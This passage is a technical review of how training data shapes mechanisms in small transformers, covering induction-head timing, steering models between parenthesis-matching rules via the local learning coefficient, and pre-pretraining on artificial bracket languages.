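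Chen and colleagues found no sign that special text triggers the abrupt appearance of induction heads. Influential samples were spread evenly throughout the period. When they replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later in training, every replacement worked better than random samples. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' explanation, in which sudden learning needs no special text to trigger it.

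### Synthetic data and how to insert it

Chen and colleagues next set out to generate influential text. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 structural templates from the top 2,000 samples for Pythia-14M, then write short programs that fill the templates with new content. The table gives induction scores at the end of the training period.

| Model | Source of templates | Without synthetic data | With synthetic data | Change |
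|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

The number of inserted samples ranged from 100,000 for the smallest model to 10,000 for the largest. The gains are consistent and show that made-up text with the right structure can help. But every baseline model already has induction heads, so a higher score at a fixed step may only mean that the heads have developed further by then.

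Templates from the small model worked better in the largest model than that model's own templates did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effective patterns do not depend on scale, which would allow researchers to use a cheaper, smaller model to choose training data for a larger one. One comparison is weak evidence for this, especially since both models are very small by current standards. The approach is still attractive because its side effects seem small. For three Pythia models, loss on Wikipedia text and on factual questions hardly differed from the baseline.

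The best amount and timing of inserted text depended on whether the text was real or synthetic. Chen and colleagues inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 samples into the training data of the 14-million-parameter model, either all at once after step 900 or evenly between steps 900 and 1,400. Real samples always worked better when they were spread out, and more of them helped more. Spreading out synthetic samples helped in small amounts but not in large ones. Synthetic text outperformed real text up to 50,000 samples, but real text was better at 100,000. The researchers think the templates had run out of variety by then. They ran each of the 25 conditions only once, so the smaller differences could be due to luck.

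*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough (2025)* also alters training text to make circuits appear sooner, but compares the results using equal amounts of computing.

### Do earlier induction heads improve in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues also tracked in-context learning, using a measure from Olsson and colleagues: the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. A more negative value means that the model benefits more from a long context. Duplicating influential samples improved both this measure and the induction scores, and deleting them made both worse. Chen and colleagues regard this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but concede that hidden confounders are possible.

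The change in data caused both effects, but the heads may not have caused the improvement in context use. Highly repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use distant tokens. To isolate the heads' contribution, researchers would have to ablate them in the retrained models and see whether the improvement disappears.

The measure is also narrower than its name suggests, because it mostly reflects copying, which induction heads do by definition. Şahin and colleagues computed a similar measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Over all samples, it improved suddenly in their ordinary model and seemed to get worse under HAPAX. When they kept only samples in which copying could predict neither token, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

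The experiments by Chen and colleagues support a link between induction heads and copying from context. They don't show that these heads are necessary for in-context learning in general, and the HAPAX results suggest that they aren't.

### Why some changes only delay the heads

The two methods seem to give conflicting results. Deleting the most influential tenth of the samples only delayed induction heads, and the heads still developed when Chen and colleagues excluded 95% of the samples at random. But they almost entirely failed to form when Wang and Murfet gave strong induction patterns a weight of 0.

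The difference makes sense if the effect depends on the proportion of induction patterns among the tokens that still count, not on the amount of text. The Pythia models and the HAPAX model trained on the same collection of text, so the 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX excluded gives a rough idea of what each deletion can do.

| Change to the training data | Share of remaining tokens that complete a repeated pair |
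|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Exclude 95% of samples at random | About 32% |
| Exclude a tenth of the samples, even if every token in them completes a repeated pair | At least 24% |
| Exclude every token that completes a repeated pair | 0% |

Random deletion leaves the proportion of repeated pairs unchanged. Each training step becomes noisier, but on average it still pushes the weights in the same direction. Deleting the most influential tenth of samples can't remove much more than a quarter of the repeated pairs relative to everything else, and in practice it removes less. By influence score, that tenth contributed at most about half of the total positive influence, so the remaining samples still provide plenty of support for the heads. Only excluding the pattern token by token removes it from every document.

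This also fits the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues found in artificial text. Induction heads don't form below this boundary because repetition is too rare or unreliable. Natural text is well above it and stays there after Chen and colleagues' deletions. Wang and Murfet's zero weight, like HAPAX, seems to move the training signal below the boundary.

The results for strengthening need a different explanation. Chen and colleagues' models ended with similar scores whether the researchers deleted samples or duplicated them, while Wang and Murfet's models had stronger and often more numerous heads when induction patterns counted four times as much. The duplication was a single burst of extra text, and the deletions covered only the period in which the heads form. After either change, the model went back to training on the ordinary mixture, where the loss didn't favour stronger heads than before.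 Wang and Murfet's weights applied throughout training, so the loss still favoured stronger heads at the end.

A temporary change of data should therefore mainly affect when the heads form, while a permanent one can also affect how strong they become. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including architecture and training length. The baseline models might have caught up with the others if training had continued past step 20,000. A direct test would be to lower the weight from 4 back to 1 halfway through training and see whether the extra induction heads fade.

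### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the claim that data control the timing and strength of a structure. Two groups changed the data in different ways in different models, and both found that induction heads formed sooner when the relevant patterns had more weight in training. Chen and colleagues' random controls show that this is not a general effect of extra text. The evidence that a permanent change to the data also makes the heads stronger is weaker, because it comes from one small model, though with four seeds per setting.

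The removal claim also has good support. Setting the weight to zero, as Wang and Murfet did, nearly eliminated induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model, and HAPAX eliminated most of them in a 1-billion-parameter model. Neither method removed all prefix matching, and neither experiment shows that the heads would stay absent no matter how long training continued. These experiments do not test whether data can select between different solutions, because they vary only one mechanism.

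These results also fall short of showing that data can create new structure. The third induction head that often appears at a weight of 4 is another copy of a component that the baseline models already have. Comparing weights of 0 and 1 gives stronger evidence. Models trained with a weight of 0 almost entirely lack induction heads, while models with the same architecture trained with a weight of 1 have them, so in a literal sense the restored patterns create the heads. But a weight of 1 is ordinary text, which was already known to produce induction heads, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers can design data to create a structure that ordinary training doesn't produce.

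Researchers could run a harder test with Chen and colleagues' samples by training a model that gives no weight to repeated pairs except in the most influential tenth. If induction heads formed, those samples would be enough to produce them in a model that otherwise has almost none, and not merely to speed up their formation. Restoring the repeated pairs in the same number of random samples instead would show whether the ranking matters or whether any tenth of the text would do.

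## Steering a model between two algorithms

To test whether training data can determine how a model solves a task, researchers need a task that models can solve perfectly in more than one way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on such a task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Wang and Murfet later tried to use data to control which solution a model learned.

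### Two rules that fit the same data

Each input is a string of at most 40 parentheses, which the model has to label correct or incorrect. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ tokens of a string of length $n$. The equal-count rule accepts the string if

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens:

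$$o(n) = c(n) \quad \text{and} \quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j$$

Half of the 200,000 training strings are properly nested, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so both rules label every training string correctly. The rules disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of each but in the wrong order, such as `())(()`, and Li and colleagues kept these out of the training data.

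| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Height, $o(j)-c(j)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The height ends at 0, so the equal-count rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the height falls to −1 at the third token. Held-out accuracy is the share of these strings that a model rejects. It is 1 for a model that follows the nesting rule perfectly and 0 for one that follows the equal-count rule.

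All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data, but their held-out accuracy varied widely, partly with depth. No one-layer model learned nesting, two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied most. Across all depths, 66 models scored exactly 0% on the held-out strings and 28 scored at least 90%, though only three rejected every held-out string. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, could move held-out accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

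### The local learning coefficient

To teach nesting, Wang and Murfet added only strings that both rules label identically. This is harder than the obvious approach of adding strings like `())(()` with the label "incorrect". They aimed to make the unwanted solution more complex relative to the other one, as measured by the local learning coefficient.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting good weight settings. Let $w^*$ be a trained model's weights, at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

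$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

Two loss functions, each with two weights, show the difference. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with loss below the tolerance $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and halving the tolerance halves the volume. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, either weight can vary freely as long as the other is zero, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and halving the tolerance still leaves 84% of the volume. The second solution is simpler in that it constrains the weights less. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ for a whole model as they do for a single component, from the average rise in loss over a sample of nearby weight settings.

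The coefficient matters because of how Bayesian theory compares solutions. It assigns a posterior probability to each region of weight settings, according to how well they fit the data and how much volume they occupy. For two solutions A and B and $n$ training examples,

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the odds in favour of A are about $n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}$. With 200,000 examples, if A's coefficient is 0.5 lower than B's, the odds are about 447 to 1. Changing the data in a way that raises one solution's coefficient should therefore shift probability to the other.

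"Equal" loss here has to mean almost exactly equal. A difference in loss of 0.0001 adds 20 to the log odds, while a difference of 1 in the coefficients adds 12.2. Two models that classify every training string correctly can easily differ in loss by 0.0001, because the loss also depends on how confident they are.

The argument also depends on ordinary training behaving like a draw from the Bayesian posterior, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis rather than a theorem. They cite *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020). Across a range of architectures and datasets, that paper compared the probability that gradient descent arrives at a given function with the function's estimated posterior probability. The two correlated strongly, but smaller differences remained that depended on the training settings.

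The parentheses task gives some reason for caution about the formula. With 200,000 examples, the formula predicts a two-to-one split between the rules only if their coefficients differ by less than 0.06. Otherwise, nearly every run should end with the same rule. Li and colleagues also found that models often settled on nesting long after they had mastered the training data, so the outcome may depend on when training stops, which the formula does not account for.

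### Finding strings that separate the rules

To choose the data, Wang and Murfet measured how slightly increasing the weight of each of 1,024 training strings would change the coefficient of a whole model. They did this for 30 of Li and colleagues' models, then averaged the results separately over the three with the highest held-out accuracy (about 0.91) and the three with the lowest (0 to 0.11). This gave each string $x$ two susceptibilities, $\chi^N_x$ for the nesting solution and $\chi^{EQ}_x$ for the equal-count solution.

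Suppose the aim is to lower the coefficient for nesting and raise the one for equal counting by the same amount. If the two lists of susceptibilities have the same overall size, the patterning equation reduces to

$$dh_x \propto \chi^{EQ}_x - \chi^N_x$$

so each string's weight should change in proportion to the gap between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet derive this for lists that are also uncorrelated, but that condition turns out to be unnecessary. If $a$ is the sum of squares of either list and $b$ the sum of their products, the constant of proportionality is $1/(a-b)$ times the size of the target. A positive correlation only makes the required change of data larger.

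The strings with the most extreme gaps included two recognisable types, both of which are incorrect under either rule:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They raise the coefficient for nesting, so adding them should favour equal counting.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, have counts that differ by two and heights that are below zero at least as often as above it. Wang and Murfet expected them to raise the coefficient for equal counting and so favour nesting.

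Some of the strings that the equation identified as most favouring nesting were correct ones with no pattern the researchers could interpret, so they set those aside and concentrated on the incorrect ones. They then wrote procedures to generate more strings of each type and replaced some of the 100,000 incorrect strings in the training data with the new ones.

| | Original data | More "almost nested" | More "almost equal" |
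|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect strings removed | – | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Strings added | – | 18,300, twice each | 19,000, four times each |
| Rule the change should favour | – | Equal count | Nesting |
| Coefficient of nesting models | – | Rose substantially | Fell substantially |
| Coefficient of equal-count models | – | Hardly changed | Fell slightly |
| Mean held-out accuracy of 100 retrained models | 0.310 | 0.004 | 0.497 |

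The coefficients in the table come from 15 of the original models, evaluated on each dataset without retraining. The accuracies come from new models, with 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data for each dataset.

### A correct outcome with a failed prediction

The "almost nested" data worked as planned. It raised the coefficient for nesting but not for equal counting, and all 100 retrained models learned to count. The "almost equal" data also pushed the retrained models in the intended direction, toward nesting, but it lowered the coefficient for equal counting, which it was meant to raise. The models shifted toward nesting only because the coefficient for nesting fell much further.

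Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes. That is plausible, since about 70% of the incorrect strings in this dataset were new. But choosing strings by their gap could have caused the same result even if the theory had worked perfectly. A string with $\chi^N_x = -3$ and $\chi^{EQ}_x = -1$ has a gap of 2 and lowers both coefficients. A string with $\chi^N_x = 0$ and $\chi^{EQ}_x = 2$ also has a gap of 2, but it raises one coefficient and leaves the other unchanged. The gap predicts only which solution gains relative to the other, and that prediction was correct for both datasets.

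"Almost equal" strings may suit the nesting rule because their height is below zero for much of their length, which gives a model that looks for unmatched closing parentheses many chances to detect the error. In an "almost nested" string, the height goes below zero only at the last two tokens.

The push towards nesting was also weaker than the push away from it. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how common each type of string already was. About 500 of every 100,000 randomly generated strings are "almost nested", compared with 3,700 that are "almost equal". The new data therefore increased the "almost nested" share of the incorrect strings roughly 70-fold, but the "almost equal" share only about 20-fold.

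The experiment lacks a control that replaces the same number of incorrect strings with others chosen without regard to their gap. Both new datasets contain repeated strings and fewer distinct ones than the original, and either change might affect which rule a model learns. Accuracy shifted in opposite directions, so these changes probably don't explain the whole effect, but a control would show how much of each shift came from the choice of strings.

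### Complex sentences and general rules

Researchers had used ambiguous training data to study grammar long before the parentheses experiments. A model could learn to turn statements into questions with a linear rule, based on word order, which moves the first auxiliary verb. It could also learn a hierarchical rule, based on sentence structure, which moves the main auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for "The dog will chase the cat that can purr", because "will" is both the first auxiliary and the main one. In "The dog that can bark will sleep", the first auxiliary is "can", so only the hierarchical rule gives a grammatical question.

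*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that tree-shaped recurrent networks preferred the hierarchical rule when the training data fitted both it and the linear rule. When the data fitted only the linear rule, they learned it just as well, so unambiguous examples can override a built-in preference. Ordinary recurrent networks also learned whichever rule the data supported.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that data can have a similar effect even when no training question distinguishes between the rules. They trained six-layer transformers on ambiguous questions, in some cases together with declarative sentences that the model only had to copy. Some of these sentences use centre embedding, where a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep". In others, any extra clause comes at the end.

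The researchers trained 50 models on each dataset, each with a different random seed, and every model was perfect on questions of the familiar kind. When the data contained no centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule, even when the data included other sentences to copy. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues argue that predicting the next word in such a sentence requires the model to connect a verb with a subject several words back, which is easier if it represents the sentence as a tree.

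Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome less predictable. When 10% of the copied sentences were not centre-embedded, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and the rest fluctuated throughout training. The parentheses task shows the same kind of split between seeds.

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct sentence structures among 50,000 centre-embedded sentences:

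| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | The model applies the hierarchical rule only to structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Held-out accuracy fluctuates during training |
| 50 or more | The model applies the hierarchical rule generally |

When only 1% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, making that 1% more varied led models to settle on the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one. Variety seems to determine whether a model learns a general rule, and the proportion of centre-embedded sentences determines which rule it learns.

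### When position gives the answer away

For induction heads, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out mathematically how much diversity is enough. In their task, a special trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time (the answer). In training sequences, $\ell$ random tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ come between the answer and the second trigger. This puts the answer at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at $2\ell+3$. If $\ell = 3$, for example, a model can learn to look at position 5 whenever it is at position 9, without using the trigger. This shortcut fails on test sequences where the two random stretches differ in length.

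Suppose that length $\ell$ occurs with probability $q_\ell$. Kawata and colleagues measure diversity by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

$R$ is 1 when there is only one length and 0.27 when lengths 3 to 8 are equally likely. The numerator reflects the strongest positional association that training creates, since each length links a different pair of positions. The denominator reflects the association that an induction head uses, which adds up across lengths because it is the same for all of them. That association is also divided among the triggers. The model provably learns to copy correctly if $R$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$, where $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of triggers, and provably fails on some test sequences if $R$ is above another threshold of the same order.

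Longer sequences also lower $R$, but they take more compute to process. Ignoring constants in the threshold, the mixture that uses the least compute for four triggers has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Every $q_\ell/\ell$ is then equal, so $R = 1/4$. Making all lengths from 1 up equally likely is far less efficient, because the number of lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers.

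The proof covers a one-layer model after a single large gradient step on each weight matrix. Like Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key models, this model receives information about the previous token from the start, so it doesn't have to learn the first half of the induction circuit. When Kawata and colleagues trained ordinary three-layer transformers, greater diversity again favoured correct copying, though the transition was less sharp.

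Even the one-layer model trained on a single length contained a weak version of the association that an induction head needs. Its test errors came from a stronger positional association. More varied data reversed the relative strengths of these two existing mechanisms.

### Does selecting a structure count as creating it?

Across a population of models, changing the data in the parentheses experiment only selects between two rules, since both already appeared with the original data. The answer is less clear for an individual run. If a model with particular initial weights learns the counting rule from the original data but the nesting rule from the "almost equal" data, the change of data did produce the nesting solution in that model. Wang and Murfet could count such switches by pairing runs with the same initial weights across datasets, but they report only the overall distributions. Such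 control could matter a lot to someone training a single model, but it doesn't show that data can produce a solution that ordinary training never finds.

Held-out accuracy also doesn't fully reveal a model's structure. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 18 one-layer models classified the training strings correctly but accepted any held-out string that began with an opening parenthesis. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training had survived unnoticed. They also found attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most held-out strings. Yet for one common type of these heads, replacing the model's attention with uniform attention made it follow the nesting rule better. A change in accuracy may therefore mean that a new mechanism formed, or only that an existing one became dominant.

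Qin and colleagues' result comes closer to showing that data can create structure, because none of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded sentences followed the hierarchical rule. If 6% of seeds normally led to the rule, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be under 5%. The models that copied other sentences also show that extra text alone was not the cause. But the experiment measured the questions the models produced, not their circuits, so the rule might have been present in a weaker form, as in Kawata and colleagues' one-layer model.

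The parentheses task could provide a similar test. None of Li and colleagues' 90 two-layer models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and only 2% came close. If two-layer models trained with extra "almost nested" strings regularly learned to count, the data would have produced a solution that such models otherwise almost never reach. The opposite test, teaching nesting to one-layer models, would be informative only if it succeeded, because a single layer may be unable to learn the nesting rule from any data.

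## Data before and after ordinary pretraining: artificial languages and fine-tuning

Training on brackets can also prepare a model to learn English. Researchers can supply data meant to create a structure before the natural text, mixed into it or afterwards, and the timing may change the result. If the data come first, the model starts from random weights, and any structure it develops has to last through a long period of other training. A model that gets the data afterwards already has many circuits it could adapt.

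### Brackets before words

Pre-pretraining is a short phase of training on artificial sequences before the main training on natural text. Simple programs generate the sequences, which have no meaning. In the samples below, an arrow separates the input from the output the model must predict.

| Artificial data | Sample | What the model has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, one type | `((()))` | How many are open |
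| Nested brackets, several types | `([{}])` | Which bracket opened most recently |
| Shuffled brackets | `([{])}` | Which types are open |
| Copying | `123123` | The earlier sequence |
| Removing duplicates | `1 2 2 → 1 2` | Which tokens have occurred |
| Stack (P removes the last item) | `1 2 3 P → 2 1` | The items left, in order |

In shuffled strings, every bracket still has a partner, but the pairs may cross. In the sample, the square bracket closes while the curly bracket opened inside it is still open.

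In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) used artificial data to study what might help people learn language. They pretrained transformers on sequences with nested structure, with crossing links between tokens, or with a Zipfian vocabulary, then trained them on natural languages. Pretraining on sequences with crossing links helped the models most.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, proposed that good artificial data should be hierarchical and also easy for transformers to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Nested and shuffled brackets differ on the second point. When a nested string opens $n$ brackets and then closes them all, a model must store the exact order of the types in the first half to check the second. With 64 types, that takes 6 bits per bracket, or 120 bits for 20 brackets. For a shuffled string of the same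 form, the model only has to store how many brackets of each type are open, and a count up to $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Earlier work suggests that transformers learn counting mechanisms more reliably, so Hu and colleagues expected shuffled brackets to work best.

Both kinds of string strongly reward keeping track of open brackets. At each step, Hu and colleagues' generator opens a bracket of a random type or closes an open one, usually with equal probability. Suppose that three brackets of different types are open. A model that ignores them can do no better than give all 128 symbols equal probability, for an expected loss of $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$. A model that tracks them can reach

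$$\tfrac12\ln 128 + \tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 2.77 \ \text{(nested)}, \qquad \tfrac12\ln 128 + \tfrac12\ln 6 \approx 3.32 \ \text{(shuffled)}$$

The reduction in loss is at least 1.5 per token. In Wang and Murfet's runs of braces, a perfect count reduced loss by only about 0.012 per brace, so training favors a tracking mechanism much more strongly on these strings than on the braces.

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters first on artificial data, for between 500 and 4,000 steps (30 to 260 million tokens), and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table shows each formal language at its best training duration. The controls all ran for 500 steps. The last column is the loss on passages that repeat a list of nouns, which tests retrieval from context.

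| Data before the web text | Loss on web text | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 3.393 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 3.354 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 3.373 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 3.338 |
| Shuffled brackets | 3.741 | 3.297 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 3.409 |

Shuffled brackets did best on both measures, but their lead over ordinary web text was only 0.013 on the first, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Their lead on repeated lists was clearer. Copying improved retrieval but slightly worsened the loss on web text. Each helpful language helped progressively less when training on it continued past its best duration.

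In a larger run, a model with 1 billion parameters first trained on about 30 million tokens of shuffled brackets. It needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the final loss of an ordinary model (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion).

### Are the early heads still in use?

Hu and colleagues tested what the model kept from its bracket training, since a lower loss does not show this. They pruned a model right after that training to find the half of its attention heads that best preserved its bracket predictions. They then trained the full model on web text and switched off the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average.

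The model predicted web text and judged grammar better with these heads than with random sets of the same size, and it did poorly with the opposite half. So heads that mattered for brackets still mattered for English 10,000 steps later. But the model did worse with the half chosen on brackets than with all its heads, and it lost more accuracy on word forms than on syntax and meaning.

This is good evidence that the heads persist, but it doesn't establish that training on brackets created something that ordinary text would not have. Heads that learn anything useful early may stay important. Hu and colleagues could check this by pruning a model after its first 500 steps on web text to find its useful heads, then testing those heads at the end of training. If they were as important as the heads from bracket training, the result would reflect a general advantage of early learning.

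In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny two-layer transformers on procedural data, meaning data generated by explicit rules like those in the first table. They then kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, reset the rest to random values and trained the whole model on another task. One such task resembles Zucchet and colleagues' key–value task, with 30 pairs in each list.

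Models without procedural training answered about 11% of these questions correctly. Starting with all the weights from a model trained on a copying task raised accuracy only to 18.8%, but keeping just the attention weights raised it to 99.0%. Training on copying had evidently produced reusable structure in the attention layers, but it had also changed the MLPs in a way that interfered with answering these questions.

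This is close to the comparison needed to claim that data created structure, since only the early data differed. The averages come from 10 seeds. But the researchers measured accuracy, not a circuit, and the models without procedural training may have been stuck on a plateau like the one Zucchet and colleagues describe. The follow-up paper, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), states that the later task ran for 10,000 steps, while the procedural phase could run for up to a million with early stopping. Training the baseline on the retrieval task for the same number of extra steps would show whether copying provided a structure that direct practice could not, or only provided it sooner.

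Nested brackets also improved retrieval in these tiny models, but shuffled ones did not. Shinnick and colleagues have no explanation for this. One possibility, based on Hu and colleagues' distinction, is that a model can handle shuffled brackets by counting but has to find a particular earlier token for nested ones. That would not explain why shuffled brackets helped most with repeated lists in the larger models, though ordinary text may have supplied the lookup mechanism there.

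Different artificial tasks seem to leave useful structure in different parts of a model. Shinnick and colleagues combined attention layers trained to remove duplicates with MLPs trained on a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells. The combined model reached 94.4% on retrieval and 82.9% on adding numbers with their digits reversed, compared with 88.9% and 54.4% for the attention layers alone.

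It is less clear where the structure that helps with language is. Jiang and colleagues found that, in 12-layer models, MLPs transferred better to natural language, while attention layers transferred better to pure code. By contrast, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that resetting attention did the most damage. After training on data from these automata, in which a small random network supplies the update rule, models had 22 times as many heads with above-chance prefix matching as models with random weights.

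That count shows that artificial data can produce prefix matching without any natural text. It provides little evidence of structure that ordinary training wouldn't create, because almost any training that rewards copying would produce a higher count than random weights. The relevant baseline is a model trained on natural text, which usually develops induction heads too.

### Structure or better starting weights?

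Early training changes the size and arrangement of the weights, and transformers are sensitive to both. Training on brackets might therefore help a model because it leaves the weights with a useful distribution of sizes. Researchers have tried several controls for this.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with random strings | Any early training helps | Loss on web text rose (Hu and colleagues) |
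| Match the brackets' one-, two- or three-token statistics, but not their rules | Short patterns are enough | Worse than real brackets (Hu and colleagues) |
| Shuffle tokens within each procedural sequence | The mix of tokens is enough | Gains disappeared (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Reward sharp attention directly | Any concentrated attention helps | Gains did not appear (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Shuffle the trained weights within each layer | The size of the weights is enough | Retrieval suffered badly; language and sorting kept part of the gain (Shinnick and colleagues) |

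Shuffling the weights preserves every value in a layer but destroys its organisation. The retrieval result is therefore strong evidence that structure matters. The language result is weaker evidence, because part of the gain remained after shuffling.

The shuffling test also doesn't show whether the baseline started from good weights. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an experiment with neural cellular automata and found a 5.4% reduction in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which corresponds to a loss about 0.056 lower. The original setup drew the initial token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Drawing them from $\mathcal{N}(0,0.02)$ instead improved both models, but it improved the ordinary one more and closed the gap.

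Shuffling the weights tests whether the scale left by artificial data is enough to reproduce the benefit. Re-tuning the scale of the initial weights tests whether a model that starts well still benefits from artificial data. A convincing experiment needs both tests, with the initial scale chosen separately for each condition.

When the artificial data use their own symbols, researchers have to replace the parts of the model tied to that vocabulary. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which starts with formal logical derivations, replaces the symbolic embeddings and output weights with new random ones for words and keeps the layers between them. Stern and colleagues do the same for brackets and automata. Anything the model retains from the artificial data must therefore be in those layers, but a poor choice of scale for the new embeddings could favour or harm layers that already have structure.

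### How long the benefit lasts

Two studies from autumn 2026 reach almost opposite practical conclusions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The standard runs used 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, and one 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Training first on shuffled brackets raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four text mixtures. At 3 billion parameters, it reduced the amount of ordinary text needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

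Stern and colleagues found no benefit from using part of a fixed amount of compute to train on artificial data. In one comparison, they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and replacing 1% of those tokens with brackets or automata did not improve on natural text alone. Even when they had only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating it worked better than adding any of their artificial data.

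The results conflict partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Yamaguchi and colleagues added artificial training to a fixed amount of ordinary training and mainly compared benchmark scores. Stern and colleagues mostly held total computation constant and compared the loss on natural text, although they also found no consistent benchmark advantage. When they too added brackets or automata to a fixed amount of text, they saw gains at 50 and 100 million tokens, even with tuned initial weights, but the gains had disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

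Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a control with 500 extra steps on natural text, and shuffled brackets beat it by about 1 point on average. But they reset the optimiser's memory of recent gradients between phases. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset hurts the natural-text control, so it may account for part of the 1-point lead. Most configurations also had only one seed. Neither result is conclusive, but anyone who claims a lasting effect now needs to match the computation, tune the initial weights and run the control without a reset.

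The two groups also describe what happens to the early structure differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues found benchmark gains only for artificial tasks that improved long-range retrieval, with no consistent link to grammatical ability. This makes it less likely that brackets teach a model something specific to grammar. Stern and colleagues found that models lost their ability on the artificial data once training on natural text began. Interleaving the same data throughout training preserved the ability but didn't significantly improve predictions of natural text.

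A model that loses an ability may still keep the attention heads behind it. Hu and colleagues' pruning results suggest that a head that used to match brackets might now match words, but those results cover only the first 665 million tokens of web text. Stern and colleagues could prune their 50-billion-token models in the same way, or briefly train them on brackets again. If the models relearned brackets much faster than a model that had never seen brackets, some of the structure would have survived.

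### Grammar-generated data

Artificial data can also show whether language models need natural language to develop the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find in them. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* examines induction heads, function vectors and self-repair. A function vector is the task information that function-vector heads carry, which researchers can copy into a new context to make the right answer more likely. In self-repair, also known as the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for an ablated component.

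The smaller experiment uses sequences of 16 segments with 8 tokens each. The program picks one of four hidden states for the whole sequence, then picks a hidden state for each segment that depends on the sequence's state. The first six tokens in each segment give evidence about the segment's state. The seventh is a fixed cue, and the eighth, the query token, depends on both states. A model has to combine evidence from the current segment with evidence from earlier ones to predict the query token well.

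A flat version of the data has no state for the whole sequence. The program averages over the four possibilities when it draws the query token, which keeps the overall frequencies the same but makes earlier segments useless for predicting that token. The researchers trained ten pairs of six-layer models, with one model in each pair trained on hierarchical data and the other on flat data. Induction scores, function-vector scores and self-repair after removing single heads were all close to zero in the models trained on flat data and much higher in those trained on hierarchical data.

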